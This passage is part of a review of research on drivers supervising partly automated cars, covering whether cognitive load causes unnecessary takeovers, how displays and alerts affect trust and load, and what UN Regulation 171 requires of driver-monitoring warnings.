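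## Does a loaded driver take over more often, or less?

Little evidence supports the fourth link in the account, that high load makes drivers take over unnecessarily. In two experiments that varied people's load before they decided whether to take over, load had no overall effect. Trust and perceived risk (the driver's estimate of the current danger of a crash) seem to explain takeovers better. But the main model behind that conclusion was built on the assumption that load makes drivers leave the automation on, so it could not have shown that load makes them take over.

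### A car that never failed

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) gave 16 people, 12 women and four men aged 19 to 31, a simulated car that could complete its whole city route without errors. Once the automation became available, the drivers could switch it on and off as they liked, but they didn't know it was error-free. Every takeover was therefore unnecessary in hindsight, though it may have been reasonable given what the driver knew.

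Roadworks made parts of the route harder. The car had to merge into the left lane to get past them, with animated workers close by. At some red lights and stop signs, the simulation paused while drivers rated their trust in the automation, their mental workload and the current risk of an accident, each from 0 to 100. The researchers promised $5 to anyone who finished without a crash or traffic violation, so that drivers would have something to lose. (Everyone got the money anyway.)

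Jeevanandam and Jain then fitted a separate model to each driver. It updates her trust, perceived risk and cognitive load once a second, using the same equation with different numbers for each:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·d(k) + c

x(k) is her trust, risk or load at second k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d(k) is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. a is the share of the current level that carries over to the next second, b is the change that roadworks add each second, and c is the change added every second on any road. x settles at c ÷ (1 − a) on an ordinary road and at (b + c) ÷ (1 − a) in long roadworks. The closer a is to 1, the longer x takes to settle.

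The model then compares each level with a threshold that is personal to the driver. She leaves the car in control if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Her trust is above its threshold.
- Her perceived risk is below its threshold.
- Her load is above its threshold.

She drives manually only when none of these conditions holds. High load can therefore keep the automation on or bring it back, but it cannot cause a takeover. Jeevanandam and Jain cite Sato and colleagues for the high-load condition, although the Sato experiment found no consistent effect of load on trust in an aid's performance.

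### A worked case

Suppose our driver enters a long stretch of roadworks with the automation on, and her model has these invented numbers:

| State | Start | a | b | c | Threshold | Level it would settle at in roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.80 | 0.98 | −0.010 | 0.016 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Perceived risk | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Load | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

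After one second, her trust is 0.98 × 0.80 − 0.010 + 0.016 = 0.79. Her perceived risk has risen to 0.22 and her load to 0.32. Repeating the calculation gives three moments when something crosses a threshold:

| Time in roadworks | Trust | Perceived risk | Load | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 s | 0.677 | 0.405 | 0.505 | Risk is now too high, but she still trusts the car, so it keeps control |
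| 26 s | 0.596 | 0.495 | 0.595 | Trust is now too low as well, so she takes over |
| 41 s | 0.518 | 0.551 | 0.651 | Load is now high enough that she hands control back |

When the driver hands control back, she trusts the car less and sees more danger than when she took over. A real driver might still hand it back if steering past the workers was more than she could manage, but it is less plausible that she would do so only because she was busy.

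The model's output is even stranger when the roadworks end. If they last a minute, her load drops below its threshold two seconds after she leaves them. Her trust is still low and her perceived risk still high, so she takes over on the open road. She hands control back 11 seconds later, when her perceived risk has fallen far enough. In total she takes over twice, for 26 seconds, whereas without the load condition she would take over once, for 47 seconds. In this case, the assumption that load favours reliance means she drives for less time but takes over more often.

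### Trust and risk explained more takeovers than load

In the models fitted to real drivers, load crossed its threshold for only one of the 16:

| States that crossed a threshold | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Trust only | 6 |
| Perceived risk only | 3 |
| Trust and perceived risk | 2 |
| Trust and load | 1 |
| None | 4 |

On average, roadworks lowered trust and raised perceived risk and load. In the typical driver, perceived risk changed fastest and trust changed slowest. A driver's sense of danger can therefore rise and fall within one set of roadworks, while her trust responds more slowly.

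The models fitted some drivers much better than others. For nine of the 16, the typical error was no more than 10 points out of 100 on all three ratings. For 13, the model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on, though this is easy to predict for a driver who rarely touches the controls. For three of those 13, the model predicted no change during the drive, and for two of them this was completely correct.

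Predicting new behaviour was harder. Jeevanandam and Jain took the seven drivers whose models met both standards, refitted each model to the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second. The models were right more than 80% of the time for four drivers, but only 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three. In one of the better cases, a model fitted to about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings predicted all three takeovers that the driver made in the second half.

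Load had seemed to matter only for the driver with 41%. This driver gave the same load rating throughout the first half, so the model could not estimate how roadworks affected that rating. The evidence that load influenced anyone's reliance in this experiment is therefore very weak.

### Why the model can't rule load out

These results do not show that load rarely causes takeovers, because in the model load can only make takeovers less likely. A driver might take over whenever she feels overloaded, perhaps because supervising the car takes more effort than steering it. Roadworks would raise her load and perceived risk and lower her trust at the same time, so her takeovers would probably appear in the model as effects of trust or risk.

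The model also can't test whether load upsets trust, because its equation for trust doesn't include load. Its equation for load doesn't include trust either. Jeevanandam and Jain justify this by citing earlier work in which the connection was weak. Omitting the connection makes the model simpler, with only 12 numbers to estimate for each driver, but it leaves out the third link of the account.

The equations also stay the same whether the car or the driver is in control. In the model, taking over halfway through the roadworks doesn't change the driver's load, even though she now has to steer round the workers. It doesn't change her trust either, though a real driver who takes over misses the chance to see the car handle the roadworks well. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to test models without these restrictions, which might fit some of the drivers this one fitted badly.

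The experiment may not have put much load on drivers. They had no second task, and Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that monitoring alone may not have been demanding enough to affect reliance. They describe the car as Level 3, but they told drivers to pay attention and always be ready to take control, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's job. The results are therefore more relevant to our driver than you would expect from a Level 3 study, as long as she has no second task, such as a phone call.

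The model also leaves out self-confidence, although *A Novel Experiment Design for Studying Multiple Cognitive Factors*, which describes an earlier Level 3 experiment, includes it alongside trust, workload and perceived risk. A driver who trusts the car but trusts her own steering more might take over at every set of roadworks, and the model could account for this only through some other state.

### Forecasting a takeover one minute ahead

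A second study, *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), tests the effect of load more fairly. It reports on 20 drivers who took the same route, probably including the original 16. It leaves out three who never switched between automated and manual driving in the first part of the data, and two who crashed.

Both drivers who crashed were presumably in manual control at the time, since the automation could complete the route without errors. If they had taken over from the automation, those takeovers were unnecessary and had serious consequences. But everyone had to drive manually at the start, before the automation became available, and the crashes may have happened then.

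In this study, a program looked for up to two thresholds that best separated the times when a driver used the automation from the times when she did not. The researchers no longer decided in advance how load should affect reliance. One driver was more likely to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. This rule is stricter than the earlier model's, which required only one of these conditions. If the driver in the worked case had needed both low risk and high trust at that case's thresholds, she would have taken over after 14 seconds instead of 26.

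Jeevanandam and Jain discuss only two drivers individually, and trust and perceived risk were the states that mattered for both. They do not report how many drivers in the whole group each state mattered for. With only two thresholds, the program could use at most two of the three states, so it may have missed a weaker effect of load. One of the two drivers has the same participant number as the person whose load seemed to matter in the earlier study. If this is the same person, the apparent effect of load disappeared when the method changed.

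The study mainly aimed to estimate a driver's state during the drive and use it to forecast whether she would be using the automation later. The method keeps a range of possible values for each relevant state. Every second, it moves this range forward using the equation and widens it to allow for error. It then rules out values that don't fit what the driver is doing. If she has just taken over, for example, values that combine very high trust with very low risk become unlikely. A new rating narrows the range further. If no value fits, the method refits the model at the next rating.

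Jeevanandam and Jain compared this with a particle filter, a standard method that tracks 1,000 guesses about the driver's state and gives more weight to those that fit her behaviour. They also ran the model forward with no updates after the first part of the drive. They scored the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability of automation use to a moment when the driver was using automation than to one when she was not. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts.

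| Method | Mean AUC, 15 s ahead | Mean AUC, 60 s ahead | Median AUC, 60 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without updates | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Particle filter | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Range of possible states | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The new method did best on average, but its advantage over the particle filter was small compared with the differences between drivers. At 60 seconds, the standard deviation across drivers was 0.21 for the new method and 0.25 for the particle filter. Even the model without updates scored 0.82 for the typical driver. It could apparently predict much of what she did from how she had responded to earlier roadworks and where the next ones were.

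To forecast a driver's state a minute ahead, the equation needs data on whether she will be in roadworks at each second until then, and the researchers supplied this. A car with a good map might have the same data, but it would have no advance information about a lorry that is about to pull out.

Another odd result is that forecasts improved as they extended further ahead. Jeevanandam and Jain think that past behaviour narrows the range of possible states more usefully over longer periods. Another possibility is that the researchers scored the longer forecasts on different, easier moments, because those forecasts could only start later in the test drive.

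### Changing load before the decision

*The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation* (Wagner, 2023), a North Carolina State University dissertation, reports two online experiments designed to vary cognitive load without changing the road.

People watched videos from the driver's seat of a simulated Level 2 car and pressed a button when they wanted to take over. Each video lasted about a minute. Before it started, they saw a grid for one second with arrows marking a path between two houses. They had to remember the arrows and answer a question about them afterwards. The low-load and high-load grids were the same size but followed different rules, so that the harder version would not also be harder to see. Each person watched three videos under one level of load and then three under the other.

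In the first experiment, 72 people saw ambiguous hazards, such as a vehicle cutting in. None of the hazards led to a crash, so every takeover was unnecessary by outcome. In the second, 85 people saw the automation fail gradually, for example by letting the car drift out of its lane, until the car ran off the road. Wagner counted a takeover as correct only if it came within a set window after the hazard or failure began.

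Load had no significant overall effect on how often people took over correctly (p = 0.83 in the first experiment and 0.87 in the second) or on when they took over. Wagner still concludes that load matters in combination with the order of the videos and with sudden changes in load.

The details of that pattern are not convincing, because they reverse between the two experiments. In the experiment with ambiguous hazards, people did better under low load on the first video of each set of three, but better under high load on the second (55% correct against 40%). In the experiment with failures, they did better under high load on the first video (86% against 72%) and under low load on the second (88% against 76%). Load could affect responses to hazards and failures in opposite ways, but differences between the videos, or chance, seem at least as likely to explain the reversal.

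In the second experiment, people whose load went from low to high took over an average of 26 seconds before the failure began on the third video, 11 seconds after it began on the fourth and 25 seconds before it began on the fifth. Load was high for both the fourth and fifth videos, so it can't explain the difference between them. Wagner suggests that busy people are more willing to let the car carry on. This fits the group whose load went from high to low, who took over earlier once their load fell, but it doesn't fit the low-to-high group's early takeovers on the fifth video.

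A simpler explanation for the many takeovers before anything had gone wrong may be that participants wanted to finish sooner. Pressing the button ended the video, so an early takeover shortened both the study and the time they had to remember the arrows. They received $2 or a course credit however they responded. Drivers on a real road don't have these incentives to take over.

The difference between low and high load also varied between the experiments. In the first, people answered 84% of the memory questions correctly under low load and 58% under high load. In the second, they answered 79% and 77% correctly, so the harder task may not have been much harder. Together, the experiments are weak evidence against a large effect of load on takeovers, but a small effect is still quite possible.

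The share of videos in which people took over at each level of load would have been more informative than the score Wagner used. No takeover in the first experiment was needed, so this share would have shown directly whether load causes unnecessary takeovers. Wagner's score treats an early takeover and no takeover as the same kind of error, although only the first is an unnecessary intervention.

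### Supervising a robot while doing something else

People may intervene less when a second task absorbs them. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, asked 11 students to keep a cursor on a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that collected items from shelves. The students could interrupt the robot and collect an item themselves with a joystick. Without intervention, the robot succeeded 96% of the time when its path was clear and 75% when something was in the way.

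Interrupting was usually a poor choice. The team gained three points when the robot succeeded by itself, lost four when it failed and got nothing when the student interrupted. Even in the harder trials, where the robot succeeded 75% of the time, leaving it alone earned an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Interrupting made sense only if the student could see that the robot was about to fail.

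For the harder trials, Mangalindan and Srivastava estimated the chance that a student would leave the robot alone as:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.20·T + 0.40·G − 2.7))

Here T is trust and G is engagement in the ball task, both on scales that run up to about 10. For a student with a trust of 7 and an engagement of 8.5, the formula gives an 11% chance of interrupting. That chance rises to 33% if her engagement falls to 5, but only to 18% if her trust falls to 4 instead.

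Engagement is not the same as cognitive load, so this may not mean that a demanding second task reduces interruptions. Mangalindan and Srivastava estimated engagement from how well the student had tracked the ball in the previous trial. A faster ball is harder to track, so in their model it lowers engagement by about 0.8 points and raises the chance of an interruption from 11% to about 14%. A person absorbed in the ball task and one struggling with it may both be under high load, but the model predicts that the struggling person will interrupt more often.

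Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because students who interrupted the robot always did badly at tracking the ball in that trial. A student who interrupts often will therefore tend to have low engagement before her next interruption, even if the ball task doesn't influence her decisions.

### Hazards and driving style

The driving situation may matter more than how busy the driver is. In a simulator experiment, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), people had to take over for either a pedestrian or a crash ahead while doing no other task, having a conversation or holding information in memory. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the second task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while crashes led to faster and steadier ones. The experiment examined how people carry out a takeover, not whether they choose to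 make one.

The car's driving style is another likely cause. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 13 people supervised a simulated car that drove the same route in three ways. It drove smoothly at first, then aggressively on one trip (cornering too fast and hitting the kerb) and hesitantly on another (creeping along, braking too early and stopping for too long).

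Trust fell significantly after the aggressive trip but not after the hesitant one (p = 0.77). Discomfort rose by 1.85 points after the aggressive trip and by 0.27 after the hesitant one. Participants were right to trust the aggressive car less, since it drove badly. The experiment had only 13 participants, so it could easily have missed a smaller loss of trust in the hesitant car.

Li and colleagues also recorded brain activity, but it doesn't clearly show that the aggressive car raised load. Theta waves at the front of the head, which usually strengthen under load, became weaker with both unusual styles. People made many more long fixations (over 0.4 seconds on one point) with the hesitant car than with the smooth one. They may have been checking the car more carefully, but its repeated stops also gave them more time to look.

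The experiment did not test whether people would take over. If a car brakes late at roadworks, its driver may watch it more closely, which adds load, and may also take over because of the late braking. In that case the load would not be causing the takeover, and making the car brake earlier might prevent more of these takeovers than reducing the driver's load.

On real roads too, takeovers seem to depend on the car's behaviour and the driver's preferences. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked 17 commuters who worked for Porsche to record why they took over from a system that controlled the car's speed. Some takeovers happened in conditions the system was designed to handle. Schwager and colleagues think adapting the car to drivers' preferences could reduce these takeovers. Drivers differed considerably, so a driving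 style that prevents takeovers by one person may not suit another.

If load caused many takeovers, drivers would probably take over more often in heavier traffic. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) covers 98 trips over three years by two people using Tesla's Autopilot. Their use of driver assistance was related to the type of road and the driver's experience, but surrounding vehicles made little difference while the car was travelling steadily. We can't learn much about other drivers from two people, and nearby traffic is only a rough measure of load. Nordhoff's interviewees often mentioned heavy traffic, but they may have been worried about how the car would handle it rather than overloaded themselves.

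## Can simpler displays and clearer alerts calibrate trust without adding load?

Drivers' doubts about the car seem to explain more takeovers than their cognitive load does, so a display that settled those doubts might prevent some needless takeovers. Our driver would have less reason to brake if she knew that the car had detected the lorry, but reading a display to find out takes mental capacity. At 110 km/h, the car covers about 60 of the 300 metres left before the cones during a two-second glance at the centre screen. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, the European Transport Safety Council cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves. A supervisor may be able to look away safely for longer while the car is coping, but she can't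 tell in advance when it will stop coping.

The usual advice is to make the interface simple and intuitive. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a UK government evidence review, recommends intuitive interfaces and feedback through more than one sense. To test this advice, researchers have to decide what the words mean, and there are at least four possibilities:

- Fewer items on show at once, which anyone can count.
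- Fewer modes, meaning fewer combinations of functions that may be on or off. Researchers can ask drivers what the car is controlling and count the mistakes.
- Signals that drivers understand at a glance. Researchers can show a signal for half a second and ask what it meant.
- Use of a sense that driving leaves free, such as touch. If this works, drivers should miss fewer events on the road than they do with a visual version.

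A simple display can still fail to alert the driver. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, describe Volvo and Mercedes models that showed a small steering wheel icon, green when the automatic steering was working and grey when it was on but not working properly. The icon is very simple, but a driver who is watching the road, as she should, would notice the colour change only by chance.

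Carsten and Martens want interfaces to let drivers respond by habit or simple rules rather than reasoning, where possible. This fits the evidence that load impairs deliberate judgement more than practised responses. An alert that always calls for the same action should work fairly well even when the driver is busy. Judging how far to trust the car at roadworks is harder to turn into a habit, because the right answer varies.

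### Showing what the car has detected

Carsten and Martens describe a Tesla screen that drew the lane markings, the surrounding vehicles and even the vehicle in front of the one ahead. They think this kind of display is better at building trust than at preparing a driver to intervene. To discover that the car has missed a lorry, the driver has to compare the screen with the road and notice that the lorry isn't displayed. The detail also keeps the driver's eyes off the road for longer. Carsten and Martens would reserve such displays for Levels 3 and 4.

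Colley, Bräuner and colleagues, in *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load* (2020), measured both trust and load with displays of this kind. Fifteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets each took five five-minute rides through a simulated city in a self-driving car. In four of the rides, the car marked every pedestrian within 35 metres and, from 30 metres, showed whether it could predict what that person would do.

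The markings appeared either on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard or as augmented-reality circles above the pedestrians' heads. A simpler version showed only whether a pedestrian's intention was clear. A fuller version also showed whether the person was going to cross or stay on the pavement. The fifth ride had no display.

Average load ratings on a 20-point scale ran from 3.0 with the fuller circles above people's heads to 5.5 with the simpler tablet. Colley and colleagues conclude that augmented reality reduces cognitive load, but the significant differences they report are between the fuller circles and the two tablets. They report none between the circles and no display. The tablet's location was probably the problem. One participant complained of having to search the street for each pedestrian shown on the screen, sometimes without enough time, and showing fewer categories didn't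 help with that.

Trust was lowest without a display, at 3.9 on average, and highest with the fuller circles, at 5.3. These ratings alone don't measure calibration, but participants also estimated how far away the car could detect a pedestrian. Their average estimates, converted from the answer scale, were about 24 metres without a display and 33 metres with the simpler tablet, compared with a true distance of 35 metres. The tablet was the only display that brought estimates closer to the car's actual ability by a statistically significant margin. But it also had the highest load rating, and participants ranked it last, just behind having no display.

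The experiment had only 15 participants, mostly students, so that ordering could easily change in another study. The participants were also passengers with no way to intervene, and the car never missed a pedestrian. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether anyone would notice a missed pedestrian, which is Carsten and Martens's main worry.

Showing more items can also help. Colley and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindemann and colleagues with a windscreen display that highlighted threats, such as pedestrians, and marked vehicles behaving dangerously or oddly. People understood the traffic situation better with this display than with one that showed only speed and navigation, in both good and poor visibility.

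A display that people dislike can, however, distort their trust in the car itself. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) compared displays of what the car detected, what it predicted and what it planned to do. People liked the predictions least, and those who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, the better displays raised opinions of how well the car recognised pedestrians but hardly changed opinions of its steering and speed control. Where opinions of the display do affect opinions of the car, an attractive display might raise trust in a mediocre car.

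### What the car is about to do, and how sure it is

A display of detected objects leaves the driver to work out what the car will do about them. For the roadworks, a message might give the action ("braking"), the reason ("lane closed ahead") or both. Koo and colleagues tested such messages in a partly automated car, as summarised by Colley and colleagues. Reasons alone produced the highest trust. Koo and colleagues suspected that adding the action could overload drivers, yet people who received both drove most safely.

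A designer who chose between these messages by trust or brevity would have picked a less safe one. Load and trust ratings therefore can't replace a measure of how people drive, though this doesn't mean that longer messages are better in general.

Displaying the car's level of certainty seems to be the most direct way to calibrate trust, since the driver could relax when certainty was high and get ready when it was low. The 2020 pedestrian study did this in a simple form, with yellow circles for unclear intentions. But unclear cases were rare and equally frequent in every ride, so the study could not show whether people used the circles well.

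Carsten and Martens doubt that a car can assess itself well enough to support a proposed "health bar" showing how reliable the system currently is. A car that is handling a situation now can't predict that it will fail in the same situation a moment later, and they point out that cars often show that they have detected the lane markings and then drive out of the lane. A confidence display can warn only of failures that the car can predict. If the car has picked the wrong set of lines at the roadworks with high confidence, the display would show high confidence, and our driver would have been better off without it.

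### Lights, sounds and timing

Drivers can see peripheral light without looking down. Löcken and colleagues fitted strips of lights along the sides of the cabin, beside the front seats, to indicate when an automated car was accelerating, braking or changing lanes. People rated the strips as intuitive, although Colley and colleagues note that the design, which was still in development, had inconsistencies. Those ratings don't show that the strips reduce load or improve calibration. A light strip also can't carry much information, so it might show that the car is braking but not whether it is braking for a lorry or a shadow.

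Sound and vibration reach a driver wherever she is looking. Carsten and Martens describe cars in 2018 whose automatic steering could switch off with only a change of icon, so the driver might not notice until the car drifted. Some sounded an alert only when the driver's hands were off the wheel. Carsten and Martens argue that cars should sound an alert every time the steering switches off, even if the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road. That seems right, because this alert is rare and has only one meaning.

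An alert can be too simple, though. Kim and colleagues projected one of two pedestrian warnings into drivers' view of the road, either the word "BRAKE" or a virtual shadow on the ground that showed where the pedestrian was heading. With either warning, drivers stopped further from the pedestrian, but the word also caused unnecessary hard braking. The shadow took slightly more interpretation and left drivers to judge how hard to brake. This is the clearest case here of a simple alert causing the unnecessary braking that simple alerts are supposed to prevent, but these people were driving, not supervising, so the result may not carry over to Level 2.

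The accuracy of alerts matters as well as their form. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, had 36 people drive through a simulated roundabout with a collision warning whose timing was sometimes off. They randomly assigned people to small or large errors. Trust rose over time in the group with small errors and fell in the group with large ones. In the large-error group, driving was also less safe when the errors were bigger.

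Trust ought to behave this way, and unlike the pedestrian experiment, this study varied how good the system was. But it shows only that people could tell a better system from a worse one, which is weak evidence of calibration. They were also judging a warning rather than an automated car. The result suggests that no choice of icon or tone will make up for a badly timed warning. A driver warned late has less time to act, while one warned early may see nothing wrong and learn to ignore the warning.

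### Telling drivers about the limits beforehand

Designers can explain the car's limits before the trip so that drivers don't have to read about them at the wheel. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) reports that subtle differences in consumer information can strongly influence expectations of Level 2 systems. Changing drivers' behavior seems harder than changing their expectations.

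Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022) tested this in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, funded by the US Department of Transportation. They showed 134 people a video about the levels of automation and what a simulated Level 3 car could and could not do. For half, the video ended with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over. For the others, it ended with benefits that more advanced cars might bring one day, which the researchers hoped would inflate their expectations. Neither the participants nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew which condition each participant was in.

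Everyone then did arithmetic on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway at 65 mph. Each of the three drives ended in a doubtful situation. The car chimed once whenever it might not be able to handle the situation, and three times in quick succession if the driver had to take over.

The endings made no significant difference to trust, to how much people watched the road or to how they took over. The only effect was that people who had heard about future benefits rated themselves as more familiar with such systems. Practice seemed to matter more. From one drive to the next, drivers took over with more time in hand and with gentler steering and braking, but they also watched the road less. (The three situations always came in the same order, so some of this may reflect the situations themselves.)

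Both groups had learned about the car's limits, so the experiment can't show whether that information helped, only that an additional reminder did very little. Souders and colleagues also describe a study by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which printed information resembling an owner's manual did not make people better at recognising when to take over. This is consistent with the behaviour of the test-track drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle, despite explicit instructions.

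Another experiment, by Körber and colleagues, looks more encouraging. They raised trust in one group and lowered it in another, and the high-trust group watched the road less, made riskier takeovers and crashed more often. But the low-trust group had also practised an emergency takeover much like the one in the test, which may have helped them more than anything they read or saw.

### Carsten and Martens's six principles

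Carsten and Martens propose that the interface of an automated car should:

1. Give the driver the understanding she needs of what the automation can do and is doing.
2. Help her calibrate her trust.
3. Encourage the right amount of attention and intervention.
4. Minimise surprises.
5. Provide comfort by reducing uncertainty and stress.
6. Be usable.

The principles come from a review of research and of cars on sale at the time, and the trials support them unevenly. The second has some support from the pedestrian and roundabout experiments. The fourth depends partly on timing. Carsten and Martens say that information must come early enough for the driver to act on it, and the roundabout experiment supports this. The fifth has very little support in these trials. In the pedestrian study, participants rated their arousal at 3.7 out of 7 without a display and 2.7 with the fuller circles, but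 the difference was not significant, and low arousal isn't the same as low stress.

The principles can also conflict. A display that suggests all is well makes a driver comfortable, but she pays attention when she suspects a problem. Carsten and Martens recognise this tension and consider overtrust more dangerous than undertrust. They suggest that some undertrust may even help safety, since a wary driver watches the road, but acknowledge that drivers who trust too little may override a system that would have handled the situation.

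Critics of simple displays can object that simplicity hides information the driver needs. A green steering wheel on the display looks the same on an open motorway as it does 300 metres before roadworks that the car can't handle. With less detail, the driver has fewer chances to notice the difference, and knowing less about the car may lead her to trust it more.

Some limits can be built into the car instead of explained to the driver. Carsten and Martens argue that a system that works only on certain roads should recognise the road and not switch on elsewhere. The driver then has one less thing to learn. But this works only for limits the car can detect. The car may misread conflicting lane markings at roadworks as normal, so the driver still needs to know in general terms that roadworks are risky, whatever the screen shows.

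### Has any display reduced needless interventions?

None of the trials described here compared how often drivers intervened needlessly with and without a display. The passengers in the 2020 pedestrian study couldn't intervene. AAA Foundation's *Human Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* describes a simulator trial of interface designs with 54 drivers, but it tested them in situations where the automation was nearing its limits, so the takeovers it measured were likely to be needed. Kim and colleagues observed needless hard braking, but by people driving manually.

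Souders and colleagues came closest to measuring unnecessary takeovers, although that was not their aim. Only the second of their three situations, a broken-down vehicle hidden behind a bus, required a takeover. In the first, the car changed lanes late and passed a slower vehicle closely, and in the third it braked late. The 134 drivers took over 321 times across the three drives. Each driver had one necessary takeover, so if nobody took over more than once per drive, at least 187 takeovers were unnecessary by outcome. That is about 70% of the 268 occasions when the car did not need the driver to take over.

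Most of those drivers were probably being reasonable. The car had just signalled uncertainty, and the researchers had falsely told them that their pay depended partly on safety. Still, the figure shows how often people may take over needlessly after such a signal. The study had no group without the chime, so it can't show how many would have taken over anyway. The reminder made little difference to the total, with 163 takeovers in the group that received it and 158 in the other. Souders and colleagues use "unnecessary take-overs" more narrowly, for those that came after the danger had safely passed, and they left these out of their analysis of takeover times.

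Trust ratings can't replace observations of whether drivers intervene. Carsten and Martens describe a simulator study by Miller and colleagues in which many people intervened even though they had said in a questionnaire that the car could handle the situation, and others did nothing even though they had said it couldn't.

Counting needless interventions would not be enough either, because a display can reduce them in two ways. It can help drivers tell safe situations from failures, which raises their sensitivity (d′), or it can just reassure them, which raises the threshold at which they act. The invented driver from the signal detection example, who faced 10 failures in 1,000 situations, shows the difference:

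| Display | d′ | Threshold | Failures caught, of 10 | Needless interventions, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 66 |
| Only reassures | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 23 |
| Informs | 3.0 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 23 |

Both displays cut needless interventions by about two thirds, and drivers would probably report more trust with either. But with the reassuring display, the driver misses 1.5 more failures than with no display. If a miss is 53 times as bad as a needless intervention, as in the earlier example, the extra misses do as much harm as about 80 needless interventions. The display prevents only 44, so she is worse off with it. A trial has to include real failures, as well as situations the car can handle, to tell the two displays apart.

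### The warnings that the rules require

Whatever designers conclude from these trials, many Level 2 cars have to warn their drivers often. United Nations Regulation No. 171 requires the car to monitor whether the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road. These are the latest times at which the original version lets a car respond to a driver who has looked away, with the distance it covers at 110 km/h:

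| Time since looking away | Distance | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 150 m | Show a request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
| 8 s | 240 m | Repeat it more strongly, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | 400 m | Instruct the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 s | 550 m | Start bringing the car to a safe stop |

If our driver looked away when the cones were 300 metres off and ignored the requests, she would reach them before the instruction to take control. Manufacturers may warn sooner, and the car must notify her in good time if it detects that it is approaching one of its limits. But under the rules, some limits can be undetectable to the car if the manufacturer satisfies the approval authority that the system is still safe.

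These rules count looking at the dashboard as looking away from the road, so if a driver spends five seconds studying a display of what the car has detected, the car has to tell her to look back at the road. The car must also tell her about, among other things, its status, any manoeuvre under way or planned, failures, and limits it has reached or is approaching. She should get at least three seconds' notice, where possible, of manoeuvres the car starts itself. The messages must be timely, unambiguous and ranked by urgency. The clauses on messages and warnings set time limits for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, but they include no test of cognitive load.

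The first request to hold the wheel must come after five seconds with hands off, or up to ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. That is strict compared with some cars that Carsten and Martens described in 2018. A Tesla gave its first warning after about three minutes, although a BMW gave one after about four seconds.

Regulators are now relaxing some of this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that they adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the amendments strengthen monitoring and warnings but also cover periods when the car withholds hands-on requests. At a January meeting, China's delegate had asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's had raised a similar question. The chair of the group that drafted the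 amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on repeated warnings in *Finding windows of opportunity*. They followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used Level 2 automation and who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers received 3,858 attention reminders over 1,233 trips with Autopilot, about three per trip. Each reminder began silently, with a message to turn the wheel slightly and a blue light flashing at the top of the centre screen, the car's only display. If the driver didn't respond, the car added one tone, then two, then a continuous one as it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

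Drivers learned the sequence of reminders. They responded faster as the month went on, and fewer reminders escalated. But they also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, which set off more first-stage reminders. Mueller and colleagues think that people learn how long they can get away with not paying attention. The reminders did shape behaviour, since lockouts (16 in the whole study) became rarer over time, but drivers learned how to satisfy the car's checks, which they can do without learning any more about how the car handles roadworks.

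Mueller and colleagues did not measure load, and none of the other trials described here compared load under few and many warnings. Frequent reminders could plausibly increase load, since each one interrupts the driver and its silent first stage draws her eyes to the screen. She might also get so used to them that she nudges the wheel with hardly any thought, which would keep her load low but defeat the reminders' purpose. Researchers could test whether reminders add load by giving drivers a detection-response task throughout a drive and comparing their responses just after a reminder with those on a stretch of the same road without reminders.

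## Can a car adapt what it tells the driver to that driver's trust and load?

The displays in the trials so far did not adjust to the state of the person looking at them. Yet a driver with capacity to spare who doubts the car might benefit from seeing that it has detected the lorry, while a driver in the middle of a difficult phone call might do better with nothing extra to look at. An adaptive system tries to tell these two drivers apart. It works in a loop:

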